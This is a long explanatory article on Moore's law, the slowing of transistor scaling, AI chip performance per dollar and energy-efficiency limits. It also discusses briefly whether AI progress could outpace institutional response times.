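# Moore's law, AI computing power and whether AI can change faster than people and institutions can respond

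## Moore's law, computing power and what counts as a reaction time

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a physical chemist who later co-founded the chip company Intel, published the first version in 1965, and chipmakers have planned around it ever since. It matters to artificial intelligence because AI systems have improved since about 2010 largely through more computation. Transistors now improve more slowly, but the computing power companies devote to AI is still growing fast. This growth raises the question of whether AI could change faster than people, companies and governments can react. "Faster" can mean several things here, and the answer may differ for each.

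### What Moore predicted

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage at one terminal turns the current between two others on or off, and engineers wire these switches into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. One Nvidia AI accelerator package holds more than 200 billion transistors, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think*.

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so at first the cost per component falls almost in proportion. Past a certain size, more of the chips are faulty and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about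 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was thin, since he had based the trend on five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause. Annual doubling since 1959 had produced a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from clever design, chiefly from giving less of the surface to wiring and insulation and more to working components. That source was running out, since a surface already packed with components has little idle space to reclaim, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from it. He saw no reason for the other two to slow down. He therefore expected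 the pace to drop to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. This fits his figures fairly well, since the 640-fold increase from larger chips and finer lines over sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

### Why more transistors meant cheaper computation

The price of a chip depends mostly on its area. *Moore's Law is not Dead*, a 2019 article from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips that other firms design, treats price as directly proportional to area. If so, doubling the number of transistors in the same area roughly halves the cost of each. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law defines it as a doubling "with minimal rise in cost".

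Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could also run faster for the same power per unit of area, and clock rates rose from a few megahertz in the 1970s to several gigahertz in the early 2000s. Since then, according to TSMC, most of the gain has come from using the extra transistors to build more processing cores that work in parallel. Extra cores speed up a job only if it can be split into parts. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, contrasts adding up a long list of numbers, which many processors can share by summing pairs and then pairs of pairs, with tracing the orbits of three bodies, where every step needs the result of the one before. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which are very easy to split across many cores.

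According to *AI Chips*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, chips became millions of times faster and more efficient between the 1960s and the 2010s. Buyers could get the same system for less money or a more powerful one for the same money. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) notes that this bargain is now getting worse as manufacturing costs rise.

### Counting computation

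"Compute" means the amount of computation that someone uses or has available. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25 is one FLOP, and adding 0.7 to the result is another. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by the schoolbook method takes about two billion FLOPs. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed per second, so a chip running at a thousand trillion FLOP/s would finish that multiplication in two millionths of a second.

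AI uses computing power, or compute, for training and inference. Training builds a model from data. For example, a developer shows a network millions of labelled street photographs and adjusts its internal numbers until it labels them correctly. Inference is running the finished model, as when a car's computer uses that network to recognise a pedestrian. Training compute affects how capable a model becomes, while inference compute affects how quickly it answers and how many copies can run at once.

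Better methods can substitute for more chips. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less compute to reach the same performance. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet's score has since fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a job that takes 900 units of compute today would take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

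Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A laboratory with four times the chips it had in the base year, and methods that need a third of the compute for the same result, has twelve times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for larger spending and 3 for better algorithms, get 11.25, and round down to about tenfold a year. They warn that the uncertainties in these factors compound when multiplied. Effective compute is also an equivalence that nobody can count directly, and an efficiency gain found at AlexNet's level of performance may not carry over to much harder tasks.

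### Doubling times

A quantity that grows by a factor g each year has grown by g^t after t years. Its doubling time T is the value of t at which g^t equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

with ln 2 equal to about 0.693. Moore's two-year doubling corresponds to g = √2, or about 1.41. The table works this out along with three faster rates of the size that turn up in records of AI hardware.

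| Yearly growth factor | ln g | Doubling time | Growth in 3 years | Growth in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 0.347 | 2.0 years | 2.8× | 32× |
| 1.49× | 0.399 | 1.7 years | 3.3× | 54× |
| 2.5× | 0.916 | 9.1 months | 16× | about 9,500× |
| 5× | 1.609 | 5.2 months | 125× | about 9.8 million× |

The formula assumes that g stays constant, so the last column illustrates compounding but is a poor forecast. The three-year column is more useful because it shows how much something grows while a government takes three years to respond to it. At Moore's pace, machines will be about three times as powerful by the time a rule written for today's machines takes effect. Something that grows fivefold a year will be 125 times as large.

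### Three reaction times

The shortest reaction time that matters is a person's reflex. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports on 1,469 adults in New Zealand who pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 excluding monitor and mouse delays. Averages in the other large studies the paper lists range from 233 to 397 milliseconds, but the researchers suspect that slow equipment inflated many of these. A quarter of a second is therefore a fair round number for a task that requires no decision, though a driver who has to choose between braking and swerving needs longer.

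As a rule of thumb, an organisation takes hours to weeks to handle an incident. If a hospital discovers on a Friday night that someone has broken into its network, staff have to work out what happened, find someone with the authority to shut systems down, and then restore them. According to Sandberg, an organisation is unlikely to cope if its leadership takes longer to notice, understand and react to a challenge than the challenge takes to develop. For example, an empire loses a province that can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive, unless the local governor has the power to act alone. Some decisions must be made within minutes. A missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, barely enough time for a telephone call, and about five between Islamabad and Delhi.

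Institutional response time is longer still, from months to years. It runs from when a development becomes visible to when a rule or measure takes effect, so it includes the time legislators need to agree on a problem, draft and pass a text, and give people a chance to comply. Three years is nearly 400 million times as long as a reflex. Some of this slowness has a purpose. Sandberg describes societies as layered, with slow-changing constitutions underneath laws, policies and fashions, and argues that the layers let people observe and control the faster parts. Control fails when the layers become disconnected. He thinks this may have contributed to the financial crisis, when regulators did not understand the new financial instruments.

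### Fast machines and fast growth

How quickly a machine acts is measured in time per action, while the growth of AI capability is measured in change per year, and either can be fast while the other is slow. Within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, an airbag's control unit decides whether to fire. That is roughly ten times faster than a human reflex, and dedicated electronics could already do it in the early 1970s. Society has had little trouble keeping up with airbags, because the unit makes only one decision and engineers settled in advance how it should make it. By contrast, if an AI system needed a whole day for each answer but each year's version could do work that the previous one could not, lawmakers would still have trouble keeping up with it.

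Fast machines and fast growth call for different remedies. People can install an automatic guard against a fast machine, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when a measure crosses a preset limit. As Sandberg warns, such guards catch only what their designers thought to describe, and they may create a false sense of security. When growth is fast, a preset limit soon goes out of date, and somebody has to keep revising it.

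Katja Grace and two co-authors distinguish four kinds of acceleration in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier inventors produced comparable technologies. AI may also speed up the invention of other things, including weapons, and technological change may lead to social change more quickly than it used to. The last of these needs separate evidence, because even a capable system has little effect on society if few people use it.

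### Bostrom's takeoff speeds

The best-known attempt to tie AI's pace to human response is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered the transition from a machine of roughly human ability to one radically beyond it, and sorted the possibilities by what people could do during it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to debate and build new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years, which may leave time only for less considered action, so plans prepared beforehand become valuable. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and is over before human decisions can matter. By the reaction times above, institutions also take months to years to respond, so they might or might not act in time in a moderate takeoff.

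Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement as "optimization power", the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of doing so. He argued that effort would jump at the "crossover", when the system began supplying most of it. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely without ruling out a slow one. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, was unconvinced that a project would reach the crossover. She gave the example of Google, which would save only 0.05 per cent of its labour if its search became 10 per cent faster and its staff spent half a per cent of their working time searching. That is very weak feedback. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports the economist Robin Hanson's objection that intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single place to improve them, so one project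 could hardly outpace the whole world. Both objections weigh much more against a sudden leap by one project than against rapid progress across an entire industry.

Other writers set the boundaries differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford, count even a transition over months as fast. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the world economy's current rate. A takeoff that is slow by this test could still be far too fast for a legislature to keep up with. AI could also change faster than the rules for it before it reaches Bostrom's starting point, while it is still below human level in many respects.

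### The argument in four steps

The case that AI will outrun society's ability to respond comes down to four claims:

1. The computing hardware available for AI keeps growing.
2. That growth yields more capable AI.
3. More capable AI changes the world quickly.
4. Institutions respond more slowly than the changes arrive.

Each can fail while the others hold. Hardware growth could stop because transistors stop improving, or because money or electricity runs short. Slower transistor progress alone wouldn't necessarily stop it, since companies can buy more chips. Even if hardware growth stopped completely, algorithms could still improve. At a threefold gain a year, effective compute on a fixed stock of chips would double in under eight months.

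Further increases in compute may bring smaller and smaller gains in capability. Genewein and colleagues think the relationship could lie anywhere between two cases. In the first, each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. In the second, capability rises in proportion to compute, so it grows exponentially too. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspected that the field might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity that extra computing power would do little to overcome.

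Capable AI might also change the world slowly. Grace cites an objection by the writer Kevin Kelly that faster thinking would soon be held up by slower processes. For example, a laboratory with an excellent AI chemist would still have to wait for its cell cultures to grow.

Whether AI can change faster than institutions can respond depends on both speeds, so the claim could be wrong about either. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to raise major challenges on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that AI will also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. Sandberg makes the same point with control theory. A regulator loses control when the system it tracks speeds up, but not if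 both speed up together. He thinks the parts of government that could speed up are the routine, well-defined ones. People still take as long as before to work out what a new situation means and what to do about it.

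## Measurements of chips: how far transistor growth has slowed

Companies can always buy more chips, but growth in AI hardware is much cheaper when the chips themselves improve. Until about 2005, as transistors shrank, more of them fitted on a chip and each one switched faster, without the chip running hotter. Clock speeds then stalled. Transistor density roughly kept to Moore's pace until about 2020 and has fallen far behind it since. AI chips have still improved at about Moore's pace or a little faster, mostly for reasons other than smaller transistors.

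### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose an engineer divides every dimension by 1.4, and the voltage as well. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of 2. With less charge to move, the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power therefore halves, and so does its area, which means that twice as many transistors fit on the same silicon and together give off the same heat as before.

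The scheme depended on lowering the voltage at every step, but in the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer get it much below one volt. A transistor that runs on a lower voltage also has to turn on at a lower voltage, and then it no longer turns off completely. Lowering the turn-on voltage by a tenth of a volt lets roughly ten times as much current leak through when the transistor should be off. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 and running them 1.4 times faster leaves the power of each one unchanged. The chip now holds twice as many, so it gives off twice the heat. Even at the old clock speed, it gives off about 40 per cent more heat than before the shrink.

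Clock speeds levelled off almost at once. In 2004 Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz processor and cancelled the planned 4-gigahertz version. A year later it was selling two-core processors. The power formula explains the switch. If a core runs at 80 per cent of full speed and its voltage can be lowered in proportion, its power falls to 0.8³, or about half. Two such cores use about as much power as one fast core and do 1.6 times the work, provided the work can be split. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, while the largest server processors have nearly 200 cores. Nvidia's AI chips run at only about 2 gigahertz but have thousands of small arithmetic units, which suits neural networks.

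### What TSMC's nodes deliver

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Node names such as N3 and A14 no longer correspond to any length on the chip. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so its nodes matter most here. Most figures in the table are TSMC's published comparisons of each node with an earlier one. The N5 row comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*, and several entries for later nodes come from its *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). A designer can take the full speed gain, the full power saving or part of each, but not both in full. Logic density counts only the circuits that calculate.

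| Node | Compared with | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Logic density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× | 2018 |
| N5 | N7 | up to +15% | −30% | 1.8× | 2020 |
| N3E | N5 | about +20% | over −30% | 1.6× | 2023 |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.2× | 2026 (N2: 2025) |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× (whole chip) | 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.23× | 2028 |
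| A13 | A14 | no figure | no figure | 1.06× | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 2029 |

N16 went into volume production in 2015 and N5 in 2020. Logic density rose by a factor of 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 between them, doubling about every two years, so on this measure Moore's law still held in 2020. From N5 to A14 in 2028, the gain is 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.23, or about 2.4. That is a doubling every six and a half years; Moore's pace would give a factor of 16 over the same period. These are a manufacturer's figures for favourable circuits, so the true gains are probably smaller in both periods, but that can't explain such a large difference between them.

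Speed gains have slowed as well. Dennard scaling increased speed by 40 per cent with each halving of area, while A14 will increase it by 10 to 15 per cent after three years. Power savings have slowed least. A circuit moved from N3E to N2P can do the same work at the same speed with about a third less power.

TSMC has mostly kept to its dates, so the slowdown comes more from smaller steps than from delays. In August 2020, TSMC planned N3 for the second half of 2022 (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology*), and it started volume production that year. N2 followed in 2025 as planned. The exception is A16, a process for data-centre chips that delivers power from the back of the chip. TSMC moved it from 2026 to 2027 on the roadmap it presented in April 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told Tom's Hardware that the process would be ready in 2026 and that the later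 date reflected customers' plans. TSMC (2026) also announced A13, a slightly smaller version of A14, and A12, which adds back-side power delivery to the A14 generation.

Nobody can quickly speed up the improvement of transistors. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that developing a node, building the factories and reaching high output now takes five to seven years, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A government can therefore find out now how good transistors will be in 2029, but it has no comparable notice of new chip designs or better algorithms.

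Moore counted the transistors on a chip, so his trend reflected larger chips as well as greater density. Chipmakers are again using more silicon to add transistors, by joining several pieces in one package.

### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

A large part of every processor is memory, which keeps numbers close to the circuits that use them. This memory is usually SRAM, which uses six transistors to store one bit. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more time and energy, so AI chips benefit from having plenty of on-chip memory.

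SRAM cells almost stopped shrinking at the 3-nanometre generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* gives the area of a cell as 0.021 square micrometres on N5 and 0.0199 on the first version of N3, a reduction of 5 per cent. On N3E, the version most customers use, the cell is the same size as on N5, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*.

This is why TSMC also quotes a "chip density" for a hypothetical chip that is half logic, 30 per cent memory and 20 per cent analog circuits, which handle continuous signals. If such a chip moves from N5 to N3E and only the logic shrinks, the logic falls from 50 per cent of the old area to 31 per cent while the rest stays at 50, so the new chip covers 81 per cent of the old area. A 1.6-fold gain in logic density thus becomes a 1.23-fold gain for the whole chip. SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm, similarly expected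 most designs to gain about 30 per cent from N3.

Memory has started to shrink again, though slowly. TSMC's *Logic*, a page of research abstracts, reports a memory density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre on N2 and a chip density more than 1.15 times that of the previous node. If logic density rose 1.2-fold, the density of the memory and analog parts together must have risen by about 10 per cent. Wei gave a chip-density gain close to 20 per cent for A14, which by the same arithmetic implies a somewhat larger improvement in those parts, but the published figures are too rounded to calculate its size.

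### The dispute over cost per transistor

Moore's original argument was about cost, for which the evidence is much poorer because chipmakers keep their costs secret. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of working silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. When density doubled, silicon could become 50 per cent more expensive and transistors would still get cheaper. If density rises by only 20 per cent, transistors become more expensive whenever the cost of silicon rises by more than 20 per cent.

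The case that cost per transistor has stopped falling comes from consultancies that sell research on the chip industry. SemiAnalysis estimated that the best version of N3 would cut cost per transistor by about 15 per cent, which it called the weakest improvement from a major node in over 50 years, and that the other versions would leave it unchanged or raise it. Hutcheson had defended Moore's law for more than 40 years, but *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025), written for the consultancy TechInsights, argues that the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than density because the manufacturing process has become so complex.

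The largest claim is in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), from the consultancy Creative Strategies. Its cost model puts a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16. One reason is that factories cost more. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16, partly because manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin pieced its inputs together from many sources. His range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars per billion transistors, and he is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

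TSMC has not responded to these estimates with its own figures. Its annual report for 2025 says that A14 offers significant improvements in "speed, power, density and cost" over its 2-nanometre technology, but not how large the cost improvement is or whether it means cost per transistor. TSMC's accounts do not settle these questions either. The company warned in July 2026 that N2 would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of the year, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) confirms that the margin fell in the third quarter as N2 shipments grew. But new nodes usually lower margins at first, while manufacturers are still learning to make them.

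A whole node adds only a fifth to transistor density, which is probably too little to have made transistors much cheaper. The consultancies are therefore probably right that the old decline in transistor costs is over, but it is much less certain that the cost has doubled.

Transistor cost may not matter much for AI chips. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and uses a process from the N5 family. At Bajarin's $5.40 per billion, they cost about $430 to make. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, estimates the chip's 2025 price at about $26,000. Most of the difference covers memory, packaging, development and Nvidia's profit. If transistors became twice as expensive, the maker of such a chip could absorb the extra few hundred dollars, unlike the maker of a cheap phone.

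### Why AI chips outran their transistors

Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, has about 15 billion transistors. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has 208 billion, or 14 times as many. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the P100's performance. So about a factor of 14 came from having more transistors, and another factor of 14 from getting more performance from each one.

Number formats account for part of it. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant decimal digits, or in fewer bits with less precision. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers because their answers depend on sums over thousands of terms, in which small errors tend to cancel. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multiplier circuits and less memory and wiring. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What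 you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, reduce the energy used on overhead. For each operation, an ordinary processor has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect two or three numbers. According to Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, that overhead used about 20 times as much energy as a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. One matrix instruction starts a whole block of multiplications, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic.

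Chips also became larger. The P100 covers about 610 square millimetres and the H100 about 814. The H100 is close to the maximum size, because a lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, an area the industry calls one reticle. For the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia therefore joined two dies (single pieces of silicon) that work as one chip. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, although both use processes from the N5 family and so have nearly the same density.

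Rahman separates some of these effects in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36 per cent a year through more transistors, better manufacturing and specialised design. Matrix units and shorter formats added to that growth. Epoch AI puts growth from all sources together at about 60 per cent a year since 2015. Over ten years, 36 per cent a year compounds to a factor of 22, and 60 per cent to a factor of 110. The two figures cover somewhat different periods and chips, but they suggest that matrix units and shorter formats contributed about a factor of five.

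### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally gave the best-known breakdown of this kind at the Hot Chips conference in August 2023. He compared Nvidia chips from about 2012 to the H100 and found that the speed of inference on a single chip had risen a thousandfold in ten years. He divided the gain as follows:

- shorter number formats, 16-fold
- complex instructions, including matrix units, 12.5-fold
- better manufacturing processes, 2.5-fold
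- sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, 2-fold

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000. The 2.5 understates the contribution of Moore's law, though people often cite it as proof that Moore's law hardly mattered. The number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chip rose about 11-fold over the decade, and many of the new ones went into the multipliers and matrix units that Dally counted under other headings. The better designs would not have fit without them. The thousandfold figure also compares unlike operations. The old chip multiplied 32-bit numbers, while the new one multiplies 8-bit numbers and is credited for skipping half of them. This helps someone whose model works just as well that way, but not a scientist who needs 32 bits.

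Much of this cannot happen again. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Epoch AI thinks the easy gains were mostly gone by 2025 and little or no room remains. Matrix units have removed most of the instruction overhead, so eliminating what remains would save at most about 17 per cent of the energy. Sparsity might yield more if developers could train models with a larger share of zeros, but forcing too many makes the models less accurate. Single dies have reached the reticle limit.

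Chipmakers can keep joining more dies for several more rounds. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 reticles of silicon, and plans a 14-reticle version in 2028 that would hold about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. A 40-reticle system on a wafer is due in 2029. TSMC (2025) had planned its wafer-sized system for 2027, so it has slipped by two years. The limit is the size of a standard wafer, which has room for about 80 reticles. Joining dies lowers cost much less than it increases size, because ten dies need ten times the silicon of one. The buyer saves mainly on the links between separate chips.

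Process improvements will continue at the slower pace shown in the table until they reach physical limits. A designer in 2026 can still count on more silicon per package and modestly better transistors, but no longer on the two factors that together contributed a 200-fold gain to Dally's 1,000-fold total.

### What a dollar buys

For the growth of AI, performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip. Epoch AI published a study of it in 2026 that covers 24 types of AI chip over the 12 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It includes chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter the researchers added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid:

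performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Performance is the number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't change a chip's score. This largely removes the gain from shorter number formats.

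Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter to 1.4 trillion in the last. The fitted trend is growth of 49 per cent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. This range includes the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

The growth was very uneven. Until mid-2024 performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year, as buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, which made up about four-fifths of spending by the last quarter of 2025. Chips bought in 2024 gave on average 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more than those bought in 2024.

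One flat stretch followed by one jump is weak evidence for a trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 per cent a year instead of 49. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 found a doubling every 2.46 years, or about 33 per cent a year. Because that study gave every model equal weight and measured 32-bit performance, the difference between the two results does not show that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s and places Blackwell on that trend. Performance per dollar seems to double every two years, give or take several months.

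The study has other weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI points out. It takes performance figures from specification sheets, which give the peak speed, but a real job may run much slower because the chip has to wait for memory or for other chips. The choice of specification also matters a lot. Epoch AI rates the GB300 about a third better value than the GB200, but Nvidia achieved this by making 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster and leaving 8-bit arithmetic unchanged, so customers who use 8-bit numbers don't benefit.

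Prices are estimates, and each chip usually has a single price for the whole period. Only the H100's price falls, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so the study misses other discounts. Google and Amazon mostly make chips for their own use, and the study values these at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times the value for money of Nvidia's GB300, partly because its price excludes the kind of profit margin that Nvidia charges. The average can therefore rise when spending moves from Nvidia to Google, even if no chip has improved.

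Still, the jump after mid-2024 shows that chips can improve even as transistor progress slows. Blackwell delivered the jump with nearly the same transistors as the H100 and without a new process node. At 2025 prices, the GB200 gives 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar.

### Energy efficiency

Computation per watt has improved at a similar pace. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that it doubled about every two years among leading AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40 per cent a year in 2026. That may be a little high for the newest chips. Epoch AI's November overview gives 40 per cent alongside a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean 29 per cent a year. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020,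 or 32 per cent more each year. The current rate is probably between 30 and 40 per cent a year.

Better transistors probably supply less than half of the gains in chips' energy efficiency. The power savings that TSMC gives for its N5, N3E, N2P and A14 processes work out to between 10 and 16 per cent a year, at about three years per step. Chip designers have achieved the rest, largely through matrix units and short number formats. These leave little room for further improvement, so efficiency gains may well slow in the next few years.

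Even at the present rate, efficiency gains do not reduce AI's total electricity use. Computation per watt and per dollar have improved about equally fast, so the power drawn by each dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly flat. A company that doubles its spending on chips needs about twice as much electricity to run them.

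## Physical theory: how much further silicon can improve

AI chips do roughly 30 to 40 per cent more computation per joule each year, but physics limits how long that can continue. An ordinary chip has to use a minimum amount of energy for every operation, though chips will probably take more than ten years to reach that minimum. Chips that work together also need time to exchange data. This limits only very large training runs, and developers may be able to push the limit back by changing how they train models.

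### Landauer's limit

Erasing information produces heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the minimum amount in 1961. Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states have become one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the bit has lost. The heat released is therefore at least

E = k × T × ln 2

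where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and if the output is 0, any of three different inputs could have produced it.

Switching a gate in a real chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Even the lower figure is about 35,000 times Landauer's limit. Engineers can narrow the gap but not close it, because heat makes electrons move at random. If an energy barrier of height E keeps a bit in place, the chance that this motion flips it is roughly e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's limit that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless.

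If a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors switch at each tick of its 1.83-gigahertz clock, they switch about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second in total. By the same formula, limiting the chip to one error a year requires an energy barrier of about 60 kT, nearly 90 times Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues likewise allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability. Present chips also lose all of this energy as heat each time a transistor switches, and they use more to charge the wires between transistors.

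### The energy ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a chip could become if engineers kept the present technology, called CMOS, and optimised it for nothing but energy. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers and added up two costs:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first term is for switching transistors and the second is for charging wires. Nobody knows the best achievable value of any of these quantities, so the paper gives each a range.

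| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| N, switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a minimal multiplier, with or without control circuits |
| C, capacitance of the wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | today's value is 2 |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing of future transistors |
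| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | today's value is about 0.7 |

The lower figure for N comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. The capacitance of wires per unit length has hardly changed since 2007 and depends little on their size, so smaller transistors save energy on wires mainly by making the wires shorter. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because they calculated that it would be far smaller than the other two uses of energy in most cases.

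At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the transistors and the wires each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all the ranges and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes as much energy as sixteen 4-bit ones, since the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency of about 1.4 × 10¹².

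At the 40 per cent a year that Rahman measured, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years (ln 207 / ln 1.4). Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the ceiling in about 2038. At 30 per cent a year, they would reach it in about 2042. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation). If it were five times lower, chips would reach it around 2033 at 40 per cent a year.

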